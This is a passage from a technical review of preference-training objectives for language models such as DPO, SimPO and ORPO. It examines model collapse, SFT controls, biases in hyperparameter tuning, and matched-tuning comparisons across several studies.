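Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on other base models, bringing the total to 17, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They count a run as collapsed if one token gains most of the probability that training removed from other tokens, or if most samples are repetitive, nearly empty or stuck on forms of one word. Fourteen of the 17 models collapsed. Six collapsed within three passes over the data, three more at nine passes and five at eighteen, though four of those five were not tested in between. Of the three that did not collapse, Llama-3.2-3B was tested up to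 eighteen passes and the other two only up to nine.

Not all fourteen models wrote obviously broken text. For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, at most 22% of samples failed either the repetition check or the one-word check. But these checks miss some damage, such as a repeated token that appears only after the answer has ended.

### A shared shift that barely changes the loss

At each position, a language model produces a final hidden state, a vector from which its output layer computes a score for every possible next token. Li and colleagues found that training had moved these vectors in nearly the same direction across prompts. The median cosine similarity between a shift and the average shift was above 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Cosine similarities between the shifts for chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

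A shared shift adds a similar bonus to a given token's score at every position. If the bonus exceeds the margin by which the original model favours its top choice, the boosted token can become the top choice instead. Across 510 training snapshots, no token became the top choice at most positions while its median bonus was below this threshold. Passing the threshold did not guarantee collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 times the threshold and still generated fluent text.

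The ranking loss does little to prevent the shift because the shift affects both responses almost equally. When Li and colleagues added the shift from a collapsed UltraFeedback run to the original Llama-2 model, the average log-probability per token fell by 14.5 for chosen responses and 15.2 for rejected ones. Only the 0.7 difference between these falls affects the average margin.

To test whether the shift causes the collapse, they split the change in each hidden state into the shared shift and the remainder, then added each part separately to the original model. The shared shift alone made the collapse token the most likely token at nearly every position in the rejected responses, while the remainder rarely did. Adding the shift while the original model was generating text made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, but random shifts of the same size did not.

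When the researchers subtracted half of the shift's contribution to the token scores in the collapsed driving model, the share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%. In another run, they excluded the shift from the rejected side of the loss during training, and no single token came to dominate the output.

These experiments are good evidence that the shift causes the collapse, but preventing collapse did not make the text good. On UltraFeedback, a Llama-2 model trained with the shift hidden from the loss beat the original model on only 20% of prompts, according to a reward model. Adding an SFT term and a penalty on the shift raised this to 65%, but the SFT term without any control of the shift gave 64%. The SFT term was less effective on the driving lists, where one token still took 71% of the lost probability after nine passes.

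### Why DPO and SimPO behaved differently

Li and colleagues also trained models on UltraFeedback pairs with DPO, SimPO and their own per-token loss. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare the trained models' answers to 300 unseen prompts with the starting model's answers.

| Training run | Passes over the data | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Answers preferred to the starting model's | Degenerate samples |
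|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 3 | 63% | 68% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 9 | 64% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, per-token loss | 3 | 68% | 25% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, per-token loss with reference model | 3 | 68% | 26% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO | 3 | 67% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO, all parameters trained | 9 | 76% | 7% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, SimPO | 3 | 67% | 63% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, SimPO | 9 | 75% | 34% | 0% |

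Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. The reference model only shifts each pair's margin by a constant, so it doesn't limit how far the margin can grow. This is strong evidence against the simple view that DPO is stable because it has a reference model.

Li and colleagues instead point to how long each loss keeps widening the margin. They calculate the lead per token at which the gradient weight falls to about 1% of its value at a margin of zero. It is 42 units for the per-token loss, 2.4 for SimPO and only 0.3 for DPO, which sums its score over the response and so spreads the margin over an average of 182 tokens. The explanation fits the dominant tokens better than text quality in general. A per-token loss with $\beta$ at 10 reaches that point at a lead of about 0.5, close to DPO's, but the text still degraded into unrelated words.

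The loss used an unusually small $\beta$, so the 14 collapses don't show how often standard training fails. But label-smoothed SimPO (TPO-S) uses a similar value.

Starting SimPO from Llama-2 is also a harsh test, since its developers start from a model that has been through SFT. The two runs from their own public SFT model are fairer. Tripling the training raised ranking accuracy from 67% to 75%, but the share of answers that a reward model preferred fell from 63% to 34%. With a second reward model, ArmoRM, the share fell from 65% to 33%. The longer run made nine passes over a subset of UltraFeedback, equivalent to more than two epochs of the official training, so it doesn't show that the usual single epoch causes such a drop.

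Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce text that won less often when scored by Skywork, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The runs differed in objectives, penalties and training length, and most settings had only one random seed. The correlation rules out using ranking accuracy as a proxy for text quality across objectives, but it doesn't show that better ranking causes worse text.

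### N-DPO and N-SimPO: a penalty on displacement

Im and colleagues try to limit displacement by keeping the combined likelihood of the two responses near its starting value. Using $P$ for the typical token probability, as in ORPO, they add this penalty to a length-normalised DPO loss:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y_w) + P_\theta(y_l)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + P_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

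The result is N-DPO. Adding the same penalty to SimPO gives N-SimPO, which, unlike SimPO, needs a reference model. In the example pair, the two likelihoods add up to 0.409 under the policy and 0.422 under the reference model, so the squared term is only 0.001. If both log-probabilities fell by 10, the term would rise to 0.12.

They justify the penalty by arguing that the implicit rewards are not properly normalised. But a language model's probabilities always sum to one, whether or not the likelihoods of two particular responses stay constant. Keeping them constant may even be undesirable if both responses are poor.

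Three models were trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the change in average score, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning tests.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
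| N-SimPO | 26.1%, −3.4 | 25.5%, +3.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, while N-SimPO's results were mixed. The paper reports a relative gain of more than 20% in win rate for N-DPO on Llama, but the gain calculated from its scores is 15%.

The penalty may account for little of N-DPO's advantage. In a separate ablation, adding it to length-normalised DPO raised the win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's score on Llama was 29.4% in that ablation and 25.0% in the main results, a gap of 4.4 points, which is much larger than the penalty's effect. N-DPO also used a learning rate about three times DPO's and was tuned over 45 settings, compared with nine for DPO.

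N-DPO also did not consistently reduce displacement. It kept the chosen responses' likelihood steady on Llama, but on the other two models, the average log-probability of the tokens that Im and colleagues analysed fell further than with DPO. It fell by 0.48 with N-DPO and 0.30 with DPO on Mistral, and by 0.38 and 0.16 respectively on OLMo. The higher learning rate may explain this. N-DPO still had better win rates on both models, which is further evidence that displacement is a poor measure of text quality.

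### Factual accuracy and confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference training makes models more confident in wrong answers. They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the typical token probability of the answer, and counted wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 as confident errors. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

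| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 46.8% | 1,701 | 0.389 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.2 | 47.4% | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |

SimPO made 46 more confident errors than DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, but lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.05 added 106. SimPO's extra confident errors came from being wrong more often, since about 13.9% of wrong answers were confident errors before training, after DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 and after SimPO. SimPO's lower accuracy is better evidence against it, because DPO was more accurate at every $\beta$. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one SimPO setting on one model.

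They conclude that the reference model has a stabilising role. Their comparison can't isolate that role because SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways. Li and colleagues tested it more directly by adding a reference model, but they measured collapse, not factual accuracy.

Ten epochs of DPO did much more damage than one, lowering accuracy to 42.9% and raising the number of confident errors to 2,137. Huang and colleagues' own method, BDM-DPO, stops increasing a pair's margin at a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model is uncertain. After ten epochs of BDM-DPO, accuracy was 47.6% and there were 1,480 confident errors. Huang and colleagues did not report a ten-epoch run of SimPO.

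### Which measures can support a claim

Training margins can help developers notice that a run is behaving strangely, but they can't show that one objective is better than another, because their scale differs between objectives. Held-out ranking accuracy can support a claim that a policy ranks existing responses well, but evaluating how well it writes requires samples of its own text.

Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are the most common measure of this kind. The benchmark fits a regression to the judge's choices and predicts what they would have been had both answers been the same length. This keeps models from scoring well just by writing longer answers, but the prediction is less reliable for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. It also corrects only for length, so the judge's preference for lists, a confident tone or text like its own can still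 affect the result. A preference for text like its own is a particular concern because the judge model also generated the baseline answers.

Training can appear to help on length-controlled scores but not on raw scores, or the reverse. In Im and colleagues' tests, DPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%, while its raw win rate went from 25.1% to 24.2%, a change within the margin of error. Readers can spot such cases when a paper reports both scores and the average answer length.

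Using a second judge also helps, especially when the text is unusual. One of Li and colleagues' Llama-2 runs had collapsed into repeating the space token. Skywork scored its output above the original model's on 24% of prompts, and ArmoRM did so on 45%.

A high win rate is also weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, as the drop in mathematics in Meng and colleagues' learning-rate test showed. Conversely, in Im and colleagues' Mistral results, DPO with an SFT term had the best average on knowledge and reasoning tests but a lower win rate than plain DPO. Showing that an objective is better overall therefore requires both kinds of test on the same trained model, with enough training seeds to show that the difference isn't chance.

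## How extra tuning can look like a better objective

A model can score higher without a better objective, even when the scores for generated text are reliable. It may have had more fine-tuning on good answers, or its developers may have tried more settings and reported the best one. Either could add a few points to a win rate, and many published gains over DPO or SimPO are no larger than that.

### Extra fine-tuning on the chosen responses

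Every preference dataset contains fairly good answers, and a model may improve just by learning to imitate them. Objectives with an SFT term, such as ORPO and CPO, train for this directly. A run with more data or more passes over it gives the model more training on these answers.

The basic control trains the same starting checkpoint with plain SFT on the chosen responses. If that model improves as much as the preference-trained one, the rejected responses contributed little. For ORPO, this control needs no new code because setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the SFT loss. An objective with an SFT term should also be compared with DPO with the same term added.

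The SFT control should match the preference run in either number of updates or computing time. Matching the number of updates isolates the effect of the rejected responses, while matching computing time allows more SFT updates, because each processes one response per prompt instead of DPO's two. SFT also needs its own learning rate, because a rate that damages the SFT model makes the rejected responses look more valuable than they are.

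Three studies from 2025 ran this control. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used the highest-scoring available response to each prompt as the chosen one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama models on UltraFeedback after removing all responses from models at least about as strong as the smaller Llama. *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models, took its chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and its rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

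| Study | Starting model and data | Start | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Tülu 3 8B, Open Assistant 2 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
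| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3 7B, Qwen pairs | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The first two rows are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the others are averages over eight or ten benchmarks.

On UltraFeedback, SFT alone produced 97% of DPO's gain in win rate. A paper that reported only the rise from 12.7% to 36.5% would make preference training look powerful, even though imitation could explain nearly all of the gain. SFT accounted for less of DPO's gain on the other benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, DPO raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.4%, while SFT left it nearly unchanged at 74.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SFT produced about two-thirds of DPO's gain.

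*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also varied one side of the UltraFeedback pairs at a time. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the rejected one varied. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. So if two objectives are compared using different chosen responses in training, the data could easily affect the result more than the loss does.

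In the other two studies, by contrast, SFT on the chosen responses made the models worse and DPO on the same pairs made them better, so extra imitation can't explain DPO's gain. Geng and colleagues attribute the harm from SFT to examples weaker than the model. This explanation fits Olmo 3 less well, because the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. *Olmo 3* suggests instead that these responses were weaker than the data in the earlier SFT stage. A poorly chosen learning rate for the extra SFT could also make the model worse.

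Controls other than SFT are also useful. Geng and colleagues tested whether DPO changes a model in some general way unrelated to the labels by training Llama-3.2-3B on answers with different numbers of bold headings. Before this training, the model wrote 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
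| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training on pairs with no difference in headings barely changed the model, and reversing the labels reversed the effect. Training on pairs where 3 headings were preferred over 2 also showed a risk, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

A repeat of the reversal experiment used general answers, pairing responses from Llama-3.1-8B with responses from the weaker 3-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be chance. The 1.1-point gap between the two labelings is better evidence that the labels mattered, because both used the same text.

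*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO. (Its printed DPO loss omits the reference model, which makes it CPO's preference term.) In such a comparison, the model trained with both may do better because of the added training. A fourth run that replaces the DPO stage with more SFT would test that.

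### The best of four against the best of twelve

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with a baseline, and every setting of both has the same true quality. The measured scores vary independently around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher tries four settings for the baseline and twelve for the new method, then reports the best score for each.

The best of four normally distributed scores averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 averages 1.63. A new method tuned with 12 runs therefore appears 0.60 standard deviations better, on average, than an equally good baseline tuned with four. The new method also gets the highest score 75% of the time, because each of the 16 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 12 of them are its own.

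Im and colleagues searched 45 settings for N-DPO and nine for DPO. If no setting were truly better than another and they had reported each method's highest test score, N-DPO would have scored 0.72 standard deviations higher on average and come out ahead 83% of the time. In one of Kruzhilov's experiments, eight DPO runs that differed only in their seeds had length-controlled win rates with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that much variation, N-DPO's average advantage would be about 1.7 points. The advantage in a real search may be smaller, because neighbouring settings often produce similar models.

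Most settings do differ in true quality, which gives the longer search a second advantage. It is more likely to find a good learning rate, and the resulting model really is better. But the baseline might have improved just as much with the same search.

### Why a separate validation set is not enough

The bias is largest when researchers choose a setting using the same benchmark they report. Yuan and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO as a baseline for HyPO, tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and kept 0.03 because it scored best on AlpacaEval 2. This favours the baseline and makes HyPO's lead harder to achieve, but the same practice would inflate a new method's score. The best-scoring setting may happen to suit the benchmark's particular questions or its judge's preferences, in which case the reported score is partly luck.

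Researchers have a reason to tune on a benchmark of generated text. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO and SimPO at several settings. The training curves were much alike, as were validation results on data similar to the training set, but the MT-Bench scores varied sharply. Some values of $\beta$ left the DPO model below its SFT starting point, which a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed. Validation should therefore use a separate set of prompts and have a judge compare the models' own answers.

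Separate prompts remove luck in the test questions, but not luck in training. A model from a lucky run will do well on any prompts, even though the method would usually produce a worse one. Suppose half of the variance in the earlier example comes from training and half from the evaluation. After selection on a validation set, the best of 12 would still lead the best of four by 0.30 on fresh test prompts. Retraining the selected setting with new seeds removes the remaining bias. Averaging several seeds for every setting during the search also reduces it, but takes far more compute.

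Multiple comparisons create a related problem for significance tests. If a researcher compares a baseline with 12 settings that are only as good as it is, using independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 46%. Dividing the threshold by 12 (the Bonferroni correction) brings that chance back to about 5%. The correction doesn't reduce the winner's inflated score, and the divisor must include every comparison, even those involving discarded checkpoints and unreported benchmarks.

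None of these remedies compensates for a baseline with a poor learning rate. Only a better search for the baseline can do that.

### Beta changes both the objective and the size of the updates

DPO's gradient with respect to the margin $m$ contains $\beta$ twice:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

At a fixed learning rate, a smaller $\beta$ makes each update smaller, even though people usually expect it to let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov measured the combined effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the same learning rate throughout.

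| $\beta$ | KL divergence per token | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

The policy moved furthest at a $\beta$ of about 0.0025 to 0.003 and hardly moved at either end. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$. Solving $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives

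$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient is too weak from the start. The margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$. The formula matches the shape of the measured curve after rescaling, but Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so the match is not an independent test of the formula.

A sweep over $\beta$ at one learning rate therefore changes both the objective and the speed of training. If a small $\beta$ does badly, the cause may be the objective, or just that training was too slow.

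Validation loss is not enough to choose $\beta$, because the loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the margin $m$. A margin of 100 with $\beta$ at 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 with $\beta$ at 0.02. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback with these values of $\beta$, halving the learning rate for the larger one. Averaged over four seeds, the final validation losses were almost the same, at 0.521 for the smaller $\beta$ and 0.522 for the larger. But the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token, and the length-controlled win rates were 48.6% and 62.4%.

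Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1 + e^{-\beta m}}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial m} = -\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For any positive $\beta$, this loss has the same optimum as DPO. Its initial gradient is now one half for every $\beta$, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the first updates. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss becomes $-m/2$, whose gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Runs with $\beta$ set to zero were less stable.

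The new form makes tuning clearer but doesn't make the model better. With SGD, the new loss gives the same updates as DPO when its learning rate is $\beta$ times DPO's, and the resulting win rates on UltraFeedback were within about a point of DPO's. The new loss indicates how far the margins have moved, not how good the text is. It does separate the two UltraFeedback settings, but the one with the lower loss has the lower win rate.

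The problem is smaller in ordinary DPO training than the SGD results suggest, because most developers use AdamW. This optimiser divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels the extra factor of $\beta$. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation works well for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. In runs with AdamW, the policy stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was a millionth or less but clearly learned at 0.001. All the experiments trained small sets of added parameters on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

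AdamW can't cancel a factor that scales only one term of the loss. In CPO, halving $\beta$ halves the initial weight of the preference term for a tied pair but leaves the SFT term unchanged, so the SFT term has relatively more influence. Gradient scale also differs between losses. At a margin of zero and a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's gradient is 0.05 and IPO's, in its original form, is 10. Writing IPO as $(\beta m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ reduces its gradient to 0.1 without changing its optimum. With SGD, a shared learning rate would favour one loss or the other for reasons unrelated to the objective.

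DPO's $\beta$ moves the optimum as well as rescaling the gradient, because it also appears inside the logistic function. With random label flips, for instance, DPO's optimal margin is inversely proportional to $\beta$. Liao and colleagues overlook this when they argue that $\beta$ only rescales the gradient and that researchers should therefore adapt SimPO's $\gamma$ instead.

### Equal settings and equally thorough tuning

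Researchers use "fair comparison" for two different designs. *When Data is the Algorithm* trained models on five preference datasets with all training parameters held constant, and calls the comparison fair for that reason. Equal settings show what happens when a developer changes one part of the training setup and leaves the rest alone.

This design can mislead when the same value has different effects. SimPO's usual $\beta$, for example, is about 20 times DPO's. Giving SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1 to match DPO would bring it close to the loss that made most of the models in *ECHO* collapse. A shared learning rate can mislead too, since KTO usually needs a higher one than DPO. In comparisons of datasets, an equal number of passes gives the larger dataset more updates.

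The alternative is to give each method the same number of trial runs and a suitable range for each setting. This shows how well each method can do with a given amount of tuning. The range matters as much as the number of runs. In the Mistral tests by Liao and colleagues, DPO did relatively well only at a $\beta$ of 0.01, so a search between 0.05 and 0.5 would have missed that value regardless of the number of trials.

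The same number of runs also searches some methods' hyperparameters more finely than others'. Twelve runs can test 12 learning rates for SimPER, whose loss has no hyperparameters, but only three for SimPO if each is combined with two values of $\beta$ and two of $\gamma$. SimPO may then score lower because it is harder to tune, even if its best settings would do at least as well. A developer who can only do 12 runs may not care why SimPO scored lower, but a claim about the objective itself needs a larger search. Reporting the best validation result after four, 12 and 40 runs would show whether the ranking depends on the number of runs.

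Testing a new method can also require a baseline that makes the same kind of change. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the average scaled margin near a target. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7%. Schedules for $\beta$ fixed in advance gave 19.1% to 20.3%, so changing $\beta$ is probably not enough on its own to explain the gain. A stricter test would use as many trial runs to tune the schedules as to tune the target and adjustment rate.

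### A protocol for testing a generalised family

AlphaPO, which becomes SimPO when its parameter $\alpha$ is zero, is a convenient example. A test of whether $\alpha$ helps could go as follows.

1. Run both methods from the same code and check that $\alpha = 0$ reproduces SimPO's loss and gradient. Use the same SFT checkpoint, preference pairs, optimiser and number of updates for every run.
2. Add two controls: SFT on the chosen responses, and AlphaPO trained after swapping a random half of the labels. Any gain in the second control can't come from the preferences.
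3. Give SimPO and AlphaPO 12 trial runs each. SimPO can spend all of them on the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while AlphaPO has to spend some on $\alpha$. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range and give both methods the same number of extra runs.
4. Write down the rule for choosing $\alpha$ before training. For example, choose the value with the highest win rate on 500 validation prompts, but keep zero unless another value leads by two standard errors.
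5. Retrain the selected settings with new seeds and score them once on test prompts that played no part in the search.
6. Repeat the procedure with 20% of the training labels flipped at random, and again with 20% flipped in favour of shorter answers. Tune both methods afresh each time, because the best $\beta$ may change with the noise.
7. Record each model's KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, measured on its own answers, and compare the methods at equal KL.

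A researcher can check the fourth step with a dummy parameter. They train SimPO once for each value of $\alpha$ in the search, changing only the random seed, and pick the best run by the same rule. The best run's lead over an average SimPO run estimates how much a useless parameter could gain by luck.

The number of new seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per method give a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference, so a lead below 2.5 points could easily be chance. Distinguishing a one-point lead from chance takes 32 runs per method, which reduces the standard error to half a point.

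We can conclude that $\alpha$ adds robustness to noise only if AlphaPO's lead grows after the flips. Measuring that growth takes about twice as many seeds as measuring a single lead with the same precision.

Comparing methods at equal KL matters because a parameter may raise the win rate only by changing how far the model moves from its starting point. Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback settings differed by 14 points with the same objective and the same loss. Plotting win rate against KL for all the trial runs helps to separate this effect from that of a better objective. If SimPO and AlphaPO fall on the same curve, $\alpha$ has an effect that the learning rate or $\beta$ could also produce. If AlphaPO has a higher win rate at the same KL, and still does after retraining with new seeds, the new score function is the more likely cause.

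## What comparisons with matched tuning have found

Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO and reported that it performed best overall across all their benchmarks and settings. Papers that introduce an objective usually report a similar result. Other researchers have since compared many objectives in shared code, and some searched for good hyperparameters for each one. None of these comparisons follows every step of the protocol above, and their results differ, but most found DPO hard to beat.

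### Eight objectives in one procedure

At ICML 2026, Gorbatovski and colleagues presented a comparison of eight objectives, in which they trained models with SFT and then for one epoch on fixed preference pairs. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise objectives, and they class ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO as pointwise. NCA raises the chosen response's implicit reward towards a finite target and keeps lowering the rejected one's.

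Cal-DPO pulls the two implicit rewards towards $1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. It also has a DPO-style term on the difference between the rewards, so it isn't strictly pointwise. But its best $\beta$ on the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.0003, which puts the targets at ±1,667. At the start of training, the pull towards these targets is thousands of times stronger than the pull from the DPO-style term.

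The chat models were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. All three went through SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The 3-billion-parameter model was also trained to summarise Reddit posts. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on pairs of mathematical solutions and evaluated on six tests, with a program checking their final answers.

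Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each objective, usually combined with three or four learning rates. But the number of runs varied widely. Their grids for the 8-billion-parameter model come to 7 runs for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, 24 for ORPO, and 24 to 36 for the pointwise objectives. They picked the best chat setting by its score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark they also report, so each reported score probably includes some luck.

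### ORPO works better without its SFT term

In a preliminary experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO benefits from doing SFT and preference training at once. They used only UltraFeedback, with its chosen responses as the SFT data. The scores are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
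| SFT only | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO penalty alone | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then ASFT's preference term alone | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Adding a separate SFT stage raised the score only when the second stage's loss omitted the SFT term. This may be because imitating these chosen responses does little for chat scores, since SFT on them reached only 6.7%. ORPO's lead over DPO is smaller than the standard error of about 0.85 points, and DPO did better on the other two measures.

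The test may slightly understate how well one-stage ORPO can perform. Its best $\lambda$ was 1, the highest value in the search, so a heavier penalty might have scored better. But the search covered 24 settings, including runs of two epochs, and closing the nine-point gap would take a large improvement.

They then multiplied ORPO's log odds ratio by a coefficient $\beta$, which the original loss fixes at 1. Tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled win rate on the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Since the search included $\beta = 1$, tuning could only match or raise the score, so luck may account for some of the smaller gains, but not for ASFT's rise from about 44% to 87% on summaries. An objective can therefore score much lower when an untuned constant is wrong for the task.

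### Pairwise objectives did better on larger models

The table gives the main results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, with ORPO and ASFT in their two-stage form. Unless marked otherwise, the chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics columns show average accuracy over the six tests.

| Objective | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
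|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise** | | | | | |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| **Pointwise** | | | | | |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

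On the 8-billion-parameter chat model, the worst pairwise objective beat the best pointwise one by 3.6 points, while the four pairwise objectives were within 1.5 points of one another. The same separation appeared on Mistral-7B. At 3 billion parameters, the average gap was half a point. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight objectives won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

The pointwise objectives had more runs on average than the pairwise ones, so unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap on the 8-billion-parameter model. The range of learning rates might have contributed, because APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate in the search and might have done better at a still lower one. But on Mistral, all four pairwise objectives also did best at that lowest rate, and they still outperformed the pointwise ones.

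Each chat setting seems to have had only one training run. As a check against one lucky run, the study averaged each objective's three best settings, and every pairwise average was still above every pointwise one at 8 billion parameters. It also calculated that a random split of the eight objectives into two groups of four would produce such a large gap 1 time in 70, the smallest value this test can give. At 3 billion parameters, two of the four chat measures also reached 1 in 70, so the smaller model may have had a real but smaller gap. The test treats the objectives as interchangeable, though several are closely related.

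Further runs on the mathematics data kept the score the same and changed only whether the loss was pairwise. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version led by 29.5% to 29.2% on the smaller Qwen model and by 31.6% to 29.2% on the larger. With the forward-KL score from f-DPO, it led by 0.3 and 0.9 points respectively. These are the cleanest comparisons, but their standard deviations come from four seeds that probably varied only the sampling of answers, since the untrained base model also has a standard deviation.

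Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat. With about 10% of it, or some 21,000 conversations, every objective reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With 5% or less, DPO and IPO did best, which could mean that a reference model helps when the starting model is weak. However, they reused the settings they had tuned for the full SFT model, and on weaker models those settings may suit some objectives better than others.

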